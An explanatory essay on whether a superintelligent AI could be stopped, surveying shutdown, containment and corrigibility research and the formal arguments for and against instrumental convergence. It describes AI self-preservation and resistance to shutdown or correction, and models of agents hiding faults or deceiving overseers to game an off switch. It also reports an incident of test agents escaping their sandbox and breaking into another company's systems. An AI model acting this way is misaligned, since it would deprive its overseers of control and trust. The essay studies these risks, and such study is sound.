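# Could a superintelligent AI be stopped? The argument, and the academic case that AI is a risk to civilisation

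## What it means to stop an AI system, and the argument that it could be hard

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. After training, the weights stay fixed and are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto processors, usually in a data centre, and gives it input.

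An ordinary chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. An agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Engineers often make one by connecting a model to tools. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technologies, lists code, file systems, web browsers and outside services as tools that let a system take actions a chatbot would only describe. The same model can serve as a chatbot or an agent, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats autonomy as a property of the whole deployment rather than of the model.

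A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps with something else. For a robot that delivers parcels, keeping its battery charged is an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). This definition leaves open how the system works internally. There is no agreed example of a superintelligence, so the argument about stopping one concerns a machine that nobody has yet examined, although parts of the argument also apply to weaker systems.

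At present, stopping an AI system in a known data centre is routine. Whoever deployed an agent can deny it the computing power it needs, as Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, explained in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* (2026). The operator can also revoke the system's permissions or disconnect it from the network. Perez describes in detail a large example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. This was technically easy, but the two sides disputed who should have the authority to order such a stop, and on what evidence.

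### Five things that go by the name of stopping

Anthropic restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The withdrawal had therefore ended the service without destroying the weights. "Stop" can also mean something stronger than withdrawing a service, or something different.

Shutdown means turning off a running system. Lawmakers usually have this in mind. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

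Containment means keeping a running system from affecting anything outside a set boundary, though the system may go on working inside it. In July 2026 several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems, but it could hardly have shut them down when it didn't know where they were running.

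*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a plan for emergencies in which an AI system has escaped control, separates containment from eradication. Containment stops the system from operating freely, though the system may survive. Eradication comes afterwards and removes every working copy of a system that has spread. It is needed because large-scale containment means cutting off networks, data centres or even electricity, which people need back. If they restore these while working copies remain, the system can operate freely again.

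Correction means changing what a system does while keeping it in use, for instance by retraining it or giving it new instructions. Corrigibility is the wider property of tolerating or assisting correction and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. Researchers also study a narrower version, called the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that shuts down when asked, does not interfere with the request, and is otherwise competent. The last condition rules out trivial solutions, such as a machine that does nothing.

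An AI system may also have started a chain of events that other programs, firms or people now continue, and shutting down the system would not stop them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between a component and the process it takes part in. They argue that a plain off switch is enough when people identify the danger in time, can trace it to components within their reach, and can interrupt it without creating a worse hazard.

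A chatbot on its owner's servers can meet all three. The owner knows which machines run it and can shut it down within minutes, replace its weights with corrected ones, and delete every copy if none has leaked. But the owner cannot undo the effects of past answers, such as bad advice that someone has already acted on.

A model whose weights anyone can download can be hard to stop because people have copied it, even if the model itself does nothing to resist. The publisher can close its own service and take the file off its website, and each person who downloaded the file can switch off their own copy, but nobody can switch off all of them. The publisher can issue a corrected version, but downloaders may keep the old one, and eradicating it would mean finding every disk that holds the file. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats finding out which hardware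 a system is running on as the starting point for an emergency shutdown, and judges the task much more difficult once the system has spread widely over personal computers.

The trading system is hard to stop for the opposite reason. Suppose one bank's program supplies a large share of the offers to buy and sell in some market. There is a single copy, the bank knows where it is, and an employee can turn it off. But the third condition fails, because turning it off may leave trades half-finished and remove offers that other firms rely on, while those firms' programs go on trading at whatever prices result. Perez finds the same pattern in chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. In finance, regulators can halt trading across the whole market. Gruetzemacher uses these halts as a model for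 "circuit-breakers", automatic interruptions that people set up beforehand and can reset quickly, and that act on the whole process rather than on a single program.

So an AI system could be hard to stop because nobody can find its copies, or because the consequences of switching it off would be too severe. Neither case requires the system to resist being shut down. The idea that a system might resist has a separate history, which began before any system could plausibly have tried.

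### Turing, Wiener and Good

Turing (1951) mentioned the off switch in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May of that year. He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept such machines in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species feel greatly humbled. Later writers have made more of the switch than Turing did. He mentioned it only while making this point about humiliation, and did not argue that it would work or that it would fail. In a part of the talk more relevant to control, he denied that people who give a machine its orders must know what the consequences will be, and compared them to someone who plants a seed without understanding germination.

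Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw speed as the central problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that people can always intervene in the working of a machine they have made. Programs that learned to play checkers were already beating their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. When a machine works faster than people do, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which patients with sound muscles fall because they get no feedback about their body's position. A working switch is likewise of little use to someone who lacks the information to decide whether to use it. Wiener also gave the example of a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt with unsaleable bottles before he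 learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that people should be very sure a machine's purpose is what they want before starting it, because a machine pursuing a "colorful imitation" of that purpose could do damage before anyone intervened. He also compared machines with slaves, writing that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

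The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

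Quotations frequently drop this proviso, as Gizmodo has noted. The condition is odd because people are supposed to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which will tell them only if it is already docile. They would need to make it somewhat docile before they had the method, and Good does not explain in that sentence how to do so.

### The argument in five premises

None of the three men made a full argument that a superintelligence could not be stopped. The modern argument has more parts, and naming each one makes it easier to examine.

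- *Motive*: the system would have reason to avoid being stopped.
- *Design*: nobody can reliably build a competent system that accepts being stopped.
- *Foresight*: people could not reliably recognise the system's danger before it runs.
- *Means*: the system could survive attempts to remove it.
- *Response*: people would not notice, agree and act in time.

The conclusion is that a superintelligence, once running, could be extremely difficult to stop. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which provides a usable measure of "extremely difficult": a system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

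The argument depends mostly on means and response. The means a system needs depend on how quickly and how well people respond. Copies on ten rented servers are no great obstacle to a team that starts looking the same afternoon, but may be a serious one to a government that starts a year later, when there could be ten thousand. The trading system is an extreme case, a program with no means of survival that keeps running because nobody will bear the cost of turning it off. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, gives three reasons why people might not be able to simply unplug a dangerous system. The first concerns means, since the system might have distributed copies of itself across the internet. The other two concern response. The system might be so deeply built into power grids or finance that shutting it down would disrupt civilisation, or it might conceal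 itself so that nobody tried.

A program can be hard to stop even if it has no motive to keep running. A computer worm, for example, copies itself from machine to machine, so stopping it means interrupting every copy, "device by device by device", as Papernot told the news agency AFP. A motive is also not enough on its own to make a system hard to stop. If an agent with every reason to keep running is confined to one isolated computer, an attentive operator can stop it by cutting the power.

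A very capable system might be able to spread but never do so. If the motive premise is right and staying in operation serves nearly any goal, the system is likely to try. A motive would also affect how it responds to attempts to stop it. Gruetzemacher plans separately for accidental loss of control, which ends once people break the connections that sustain it, and for adversarial loss of control, in which the system adapts to each countermeasure. Unlike a worm, which carries the tricks its author gave it, a superintelligence with a motive could presumably invent new ones while people were still dealing with the old.

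The design and foresight premises concern the two chances to avoid the contest. If the design premise is false, builders can make a superintelligence that accepts shutdown. If the foresight premise is false, they can find out that a particular system is dangerous and never start it. These safeguards work only if builders use them. A builder might skip the safe design to save money, or see the warning and run the system anyway. Refuting one of these two premises would therefore greatly narrow the conclusion, from any superintelligence to those made by careless or reckless builders.

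The five premises also depend on one another. A system with reason to avoid shutdown has the same reason to look harmless during testing, which makes the danger harder to foresee and so delays the response. Anyone who multiplies the premises' probabilities should therefore estimate each one assuming the earlier ones hold. Treating the premises as independent would probably give too low a figure.

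Even all five together do not establish that the system would do great harm. A program could be impossible to remove yet do little damage, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe is not evidence for every step. Whether a system is hard to stop matters because stopping it is the usual remedy when something else has gone wrong.

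## Why an AI system might resist being switched off

The motive premise is that a superintelligence would have reason to avoid shutdown, whether or not it fears death or values its own existence. The standard illustration, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. As Tarsney (2025) summarises it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. So it has reason to keep people away from its off switch until it has delivered the coffee.

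Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued that almost any goal would give an AI system a reason to avoid being switched off. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both expected an intelligent agent to try to survive, keep its final goals, improve itself and acquire resources, even if people know nothing about those goals. Bostrom combined this with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence that its goals will match people's.

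The inference from "staying on helps with most goals" to "most agents will avoid shutdown" takes several steps:

1. For most final goals, in most situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps operating.
2. A capable agent can work this out, so it has an instrumental reason to keep operating.
3. This reason usually outweighs the costs and risks of acting on it, and anything else the agent cares about.
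4. So most agents will try to keep operating.
5. Shutdown ends operation, so most agents will try to avoid shutdown.

Informal versions tend to leave out step 3. Gallow points out that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Most objections to the motive premise are to step 3, though some concern the word "most". There are infinitely many possible goals, so it isn't obvious what "most" of them could mean.

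### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave "most" a precise meaning using a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in one of a finite number of states and chooses an action, which takes it to another state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed, varied the reward function, and examined which actions were optimal for most reward functions. They represented shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

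Suppose, for example, that an agent can enter a shutdown state or one of three other states, and that it stays in whichever state it enters. If the rewards of all four states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in one case in four. With k alternatives, shutdown is best in one case in k+1, so an agent with a random goal and 99 alternatives would choose shutdown 1% of the time.

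The argument does not depend on how goals are distributed. Suppose a goal gives shutdown a reward of 9 and gives A, B and C, the states an AI can reach by staying on, rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Swapping shutdown's reward with A's produces a goal that favours A, and swapping it with B's or C's produces a goal that favours that state instead. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues' proofs use swaps like these, and by "most" they mean most rearrangements of the same rewards among the states.

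"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" includes a theorem about shutdown that covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Such agents tend to avoid a terminal state if they could end up in several other places instead. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach one "game over" state by going left and thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's actual score. The result depends on how much the agent values later rewards. In the paper's main example, an agent that counts only the next reward is equally likely to do best by going either way, even though one direction leaves it more options.

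The four-state example also assumes that resisting shutdown carries no penalty. Dropping that assumption illustrates Gallow's point about billionaires. Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an agent must get past an operator to reach A, B or C, at a penalty of 0.2. The share of goals that favour resistance then falls from 75% to about 55%, and with a penalty of 0.5 it falls to about 27%. Adding more alternatives also no longer pushes the share towards 100%. With a penalty of 0.5 it can never exceed half, because an agent that values shutdown at more than 0.5 has nothing to gain by resisting.

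The action that leaves an agent with more options is also not always the best one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a position of greater power, measured by how well an agent could do from there on average across goals. Yet that action is optimal for only a third of the goals, while the alternative is optimal for two-thirds.

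Turner and colleagues list further limits. Their agents see the whole environment and act optimally, which real systems rarely do, and AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than an arbitrary one. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They found that the tendency to seek power needs only "retargetability", roughly meaning that rearranging the rewards can redirect the agent's choice from one set of actions to another. Many imperfect ways of making decisions have this property.

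### Whether survival keeps more options open

The one-in-four figure depends on treating shutdown as a single state, but a machine's goal may concern what happens after it is switched off. A coffee robot switched off just after putting the cup on the table has still achieved its goal. If the model had a separate shutdown state for each way the world could go afterwards, the figure might be different.

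Tarsney's version compares sets of lotteries instead of counting states. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and an agent's position is described by the set of lotteries it can bring about. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. A surviving agent could, with some idealisation, get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also bring about others. Its set therefore contains the destroyed agent's set, and Tarsney proves that an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as he thinks survival typically does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

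Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion with similar tools. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. In a series of choices, however, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases, and more likely to choose acts that allow her more choices later. For example, if she can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for later prizes, she will probably wait, because she would stop only if she wanted today's prize more than any later one.

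Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so Sia will often prefer it if her desires are chosen at random.

The example shows that survival does not always keep more options open, but an ordinary shutdown leaves the system with no further choices, while staying on usually leaves it with many. The bias Gallow does find therefore works against an ordinary shutdown. His example fits a temporary shutdown better, because a system that expects its operators to restart it, and to give it more to do if it cooperates, might keep more options open by accepting the pause.

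Tarsney and Gallow also differ over what counts as the same outcome. Tarsney's argument treats "off" and "on but doing nothing" as equivalent for the agent. Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about how an outcome came about as well as what it is. If Sia prefers being off to being on and idle, survival does not simply give her the options shutdown offers plus some more. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real systems have such goals, which neither proof establishes.

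The bias towards keeping desires could lead an AI to resist correction as well as shutdown. Gallow grants that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down in order to change her desires. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Even if they are right, an agent that still has its goal has the same reason to stay on as the coffee robot, because it can't pursue the goal once it is switched off.

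### Goals that come from training

Developers try to train an AI system to have the goals they want, rather than picking its goals at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask how much of the earlier result still holds for trained agents. They assume that an agent learns some goal in training, though perhaps not the one its trainers intended. The "training-compatible goal set" is the set of all goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

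One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that learned to reach the end earned the same reward as one that learned to reach the coin. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it cannot get from there to any state it met in training. Swapping the rewards of these new states does not change how well a goal fits the training data, so the swapping argument still applies. They add that the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but can return to some of the other states and collect their rewards repeatedly.

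Suppose a goal gives a reward of 10 for shutdown and 4 for each visit to a state that the agent can return to if it stays on. If the repeated visits, discounted for delay, are worth two visits in total, staying on is worth 8, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes staying on worth 20 and shutting down worth 4, so the agent stays on. If n states allow such a swap, at least n out of every n+1 goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is again at least three-quarters.

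To turn this fraction into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this is implausible. He imagines a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then finds an unattended albino snake, which it has never come across before. If every compatible goal is equally likely, what the system has learned has no bearing on albino snakes, and the chance that it will leave this one alone is at most a half. Actual models instead learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases fairly reliably. Thorstad argues that a system could likewise learn from familiar cases that it should honour a request to shut down.

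Thorstad is right that n/(n+1) is not a credible estimate for present models, and Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the simplifications they would like later work to relax. But generalisation doesn't always favour the operator. The CoinRun agent applied the wrong lesson to new levels. A system trained to finish its tasks and follow instructions might learn "stop when told" or "finish the job", and these lead to different behaviour only when somebody interrupts a job. Thorstad thinks it is reasonable to worry that current training includes little experience with shutdown requests, and he is sympathetic to adding more. Krakovna and Kramar's result therefore shows that it is possible for a system to have a perfect training record and still have a goal that favours avoiding shutdown.

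*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) argues that training might favour such goals. A system with unwanted goals may expect its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and so behave well while they are watching. It would then earn high rewards, and training would strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. This argument assumes that the system already has unwanted goals and understands its own situation, so it better explains how such goals could persist than how they would arise.

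### Other things the system cares about

Thorstad's main objection to the informal argument is that agents may have more than one final goal. Suppose the coffee robot also cares about respecting its owner's wishes. Staying on would help it fetch the coffee, but if its owner has told it to switch off, staying on would work against the other goal. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that survival helps with the agent's goals taken together, which depends on what those goals are and how much weight each has.

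This objection might not change much if we knew nothing about an agent's goals. Tarsney suggests that an agent drawn at random is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. But developers try to build systems that respect instructions, and if they succeed even moderately well, the proportions among random goals are a poor guide to the goals those systems will have. The objection therefore makes much of the argument depend on the design premise, to which Elliott Thornley's theorem about shutdown and the "off-switch game" are also relevant.

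Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would defeat many goals. A system whose goals depend on human welfare has good reason not to cause one, and to accept shutdown if its actions are about to do so. He therefore thinks proponents must show more than a general tendency to avoid shutdown. They must show that systems would resist it even when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

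This is a fair demand on anyone who uses the shutdown problem to argue for existential risk. The motive premise is a weaker claim, since a system may resist shutdown while doing something much less harmful, or while wrongly believing that it is doing no harm. The objection also does not apply to a system whose goals do not depend on people. If its only goal is to calculate digits of pi, human extinction need not hinder it, as long as its power supply lasts.

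A system's motive to resist may also be weak. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI system might likewise prefer to stay on, but not strongly enough to deceive or harm anyone. Such a system would satisfy step 2 of the argument but not step 3.

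### Drives that nobody built in

Yann LeCun, a prominent machine learning researcher, argues that a machine would have a drive for self-preservation only if somebody built one into it. People and animals have this drive because evolution favoured ancestors that stayed alive, and AI systems do not share that history. Turner and colleagues cite an article by LeCun and Anthony Zador as an example of the view that worries about power-seeking machines come from treating machines as human.

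The objection is plausible as a claim about instincts, but the coffee robot does not need an instinct to resist being switched off. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replies that some versions of the objection fail to address instrumental convergence. That argument rests on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, not on a comparison with humans. In a modest example from Atari games, Turner and colleagues note that avoiding virtual death helps both an agent trying to finish the game and one trying only to satisfy its curiosity, so neither needs survival as a separate goal.

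Carlsmith raises a related but better objection. Evolution was not trying to produce creatures that avoid seeking power, but AI developers can try to build systems that avoid it, and this may not be very hard. If so, LeCun would be right that AI systems need not have a motive to seek power, though wrong that they could have one only if someone put it there deliberately.

Other critics doubt that AI systems pursue goals in the way the argument requires. Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting anything, as most technology does now. The formal results assume that a system maximises expected utility, or at least that its choices respond systematically to rewards. A common defence is that any agent that does not maximise expected utility can be led into choices that guarantee a loss, so training will remove such behaviour.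 Tarsney, whose own proofs assume maximisation, is sceptical of this defence, and Thorstad cites work by Adam Bales that challenges it.

However, the motive premise does not require strict maximisation. The coffee robot only has to compare the outcomes of its actions, even roughly, and choose accordingly. Tarsney expects developers to build increasingly agentic systems, because software that carries out complex plans can replace human labour. The objection therefore applies well to a program that only answers questions, but much less well to agents that companies build to complete projects.

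### What the premise needs

The premise that a superintelligent AI would have a motive to resist being switched off holds only under several assumptions about the system's goals. Some of these assumptions are more plausible than others for systems trained the way today's are.

The argument applies only if the system chooses actions for their results. This reasonably describes today's agents while they work on a task, even if their goals are less stable than those in the models.

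To have a reason to resist shutdown, an AI system must also have something left to achieve. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk, an example from Gallow, has no reason to keep running once the milk has arrived. Most tasks people now give agents have an end, which suggests that a motive to resist shutdown would last about as long as the task. An agent with an open-ended task, such as running a business at a profit, always has unfinished work.

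A third assumption, and the most doubtful, is that the system gives at least as much weight to finishing its work as to accepting shutdown. Developers train current models to follow instructions, so the models' goals are not a random sample of possible goals, and Thorstad's point about generalisation gives some reason to expect this training to carry over to new situations. But the models also learn to complete tasks, and theory is not enough to predict which training will prevail when the two conflict. Experiments on current models are a better guide, though their results have been mixed.

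Finally, the benefits of resisting must outweigh the drawbacks. They usually don't for a system that operators can easily catch and switch off, but a superintelligence might have a better chance of succeeding. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome could satisfy nearly any goal. He thinks it may predict little where even the strongest agents have powerful rivals. Gallow warns against assuming that the drawbacks shrink as intelligence grows, since a drawback is whatever the agent doesn't want, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would not want. This warning is sound for drawbacks such as lost time or broken promises, but greater ability should reduce the chance of failure whatever the system wants.

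If all four assumptions hold, even a system with no survival instinct has a strong enough reason to act to avoid shutdown. The wider argument is only that a superintelligence could be extremely difficult to stop, so it does not depend on the assumptions holding for most systems. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The theory does not support that figure or any other for systems that developers have trained to accept shutdown, because the probability depends on how well the training works.

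## Whether a system can be designed to accept being switched off

A motive to resist shutdown matters much less if developers can build systems without one. The design premise is that nobody can yet do this reliably while keeping the system competent.

Much existing software has no way to resist being switched off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. When an agent knows about its off switch and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on what the agent wants, or at least acts as if it wants. Researchers have therefore looked for preferences that would lead a capable agent to leave the switch alone.

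### What the design has to achieve

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
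4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Without the fourth condition, an agent could write a second program that had no shutdown button, then shut down when its own button was pressed.

Thornley works only on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a competent agent that shuts down on request without interfering with the request. In his version, the request is a button press, and the agent interferes if it tries either to cause or to prevent the press. He requires competence because developers might build useful but unsafe agents if the only safe ones were useless. *Human Control* (2023) mathematically defines a related property, "shutdown instructability", and proves that an agent with this property shuts down when it should, leaves people their autonomy and avoids harming its user. The harder task is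 to find goals that would make a capable agent behave this way.

### Rewarding an agent for shutting down

An obvious idea is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues examined this in a simple model. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It pursues its normal goal unless they press the button, in which case it earns a fixed reward for shutting down. The agent's first action depends on the size of that reward.

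Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 points to the agent, and that the programmers will press the shutdown button with a probability of 50%. The agent could lower this to 10% by hiding a fault, or raise it to 90% by causing trouble. Either trick takes effort, so carrying on afterwards is worth only 9. If shutdown is worth 4 points, the agent averages 7 points by leaving the button alone and 8.5 by hiding the fault, so it hides the fault. If shutdown is worth 16 points, it averages 13 by leaving the button alone and 15.3 by causing trouble, so it causes trouble. It leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25 points. The less effort the tricks take, the narrower this range becomes, and if they take no effort, shutdown must be worth exactly 10.

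Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent that values shutdown too little will accept losses to prevent it, and an agent that values it too much will accept losses to cause it. The second kind may be more dangerous, because it might deliberately do harm to make its programmers switch it off.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates an agent in a very small artificial world. The agent earns one reward for pursuing its own aims and another for caring for a supervisor. If the reward for care is less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own aims, the agent does best by switching the supervisor off. At one setting, agents in designs that relied on stop requests frequently did this in all five runs of each design, while agents in designs that relied on correction almost never did. To prevent this, the reward for care would have to grow along with the reward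 for the agent's own aims.

In the simplest model, a designer can set the reward for shutdown equal to the value of carrying on, so that the agent is indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. But a real agent's prospects keep changing, and the reward would have to change with them. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote "Corrigibility", proposed a correcting term that makes this adjustment. Thornley thinks the approach shows some promise but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents still fail to be safely shutdownable. A merely indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, which the third condition of corrigibility requires.

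Another possible fix is to penalise the agent for tampering or deception. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, so it would look for methods that the designers' definition of deception does not cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil. Thornley has a similar doubt about training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. The training might succeed, but "tampering" is a complicated concept, and nobody can currently inspect a system well enough to be confident that its aversion is general and strong enough.

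### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give a robot a positive reason to keep its off switch working. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind, and it can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

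Suppose the robot estimates a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to the person and 0.4 that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person never makes mistakes, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Deferring to them is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which makes it the robot's best option.

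Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that deferring to the person is the robot's best choice, however confident it is, if the person always chooses correctly and the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. Such a person switches the robot off only when its action would have done harm, so a robot with this goal loses nothing by being switched off.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e, which is above zero as long as the person errs less than about 43% of the time. Above that rate, the robot does best to switch itself off.

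The robot is less willing to defer when it is more confident. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it defers only if e is below about 0.095.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer, person never errs | Defer, person errs 5% of the time | Defer, person errs 20% of the time |
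|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.98 | 7.4 |

A confident robot that serves a person who errs 20% of the time therefore acts without asking. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot defers more readily if designers make it less certain than the evidence justifies, but it also produces less value. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference will reduce its value more in complex work.

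They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the switch. If it had other ways to learn, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself whether to act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the person and the AI each know things the other does not, the AI may have reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. The AI can always defer to a perfectly rational person who has all the information, and it never needs to defer if it has all the information itself.

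Programmers' mistakes can also remove the incentive to defer. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the game, to construct cases in which an error in the robot's model of what people value leaves it with no reason to obey a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues had described such a case two years earlier, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

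### Why deference is not guaranteed

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the game's result depends on unrealistic assumptions even when the robot has the right goal. His first objection is that an agent may not value learning. The reasoning behind the game resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid information in case it is misleading, and developers might want agents to be cautious in this way. Exact revision is also too hard to compute in many realistic problems, so a sensible agent would allow for some chance of revising its beliefs wrongly. In some situations, it would then do best to refuse the information.

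Neth's second objection is that people send misleading signals because they lie, deceive themselves or fail to make themselves heard. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. Because the difference is so small, if Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking.

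Rob still has no objection to hearing Alice's answer, but he has reason to avoid being bound by it. If he could choose freely after hearing it, he would never expect to lose by listening, though at an error rate of 2% he would book the hotel whatever she said.

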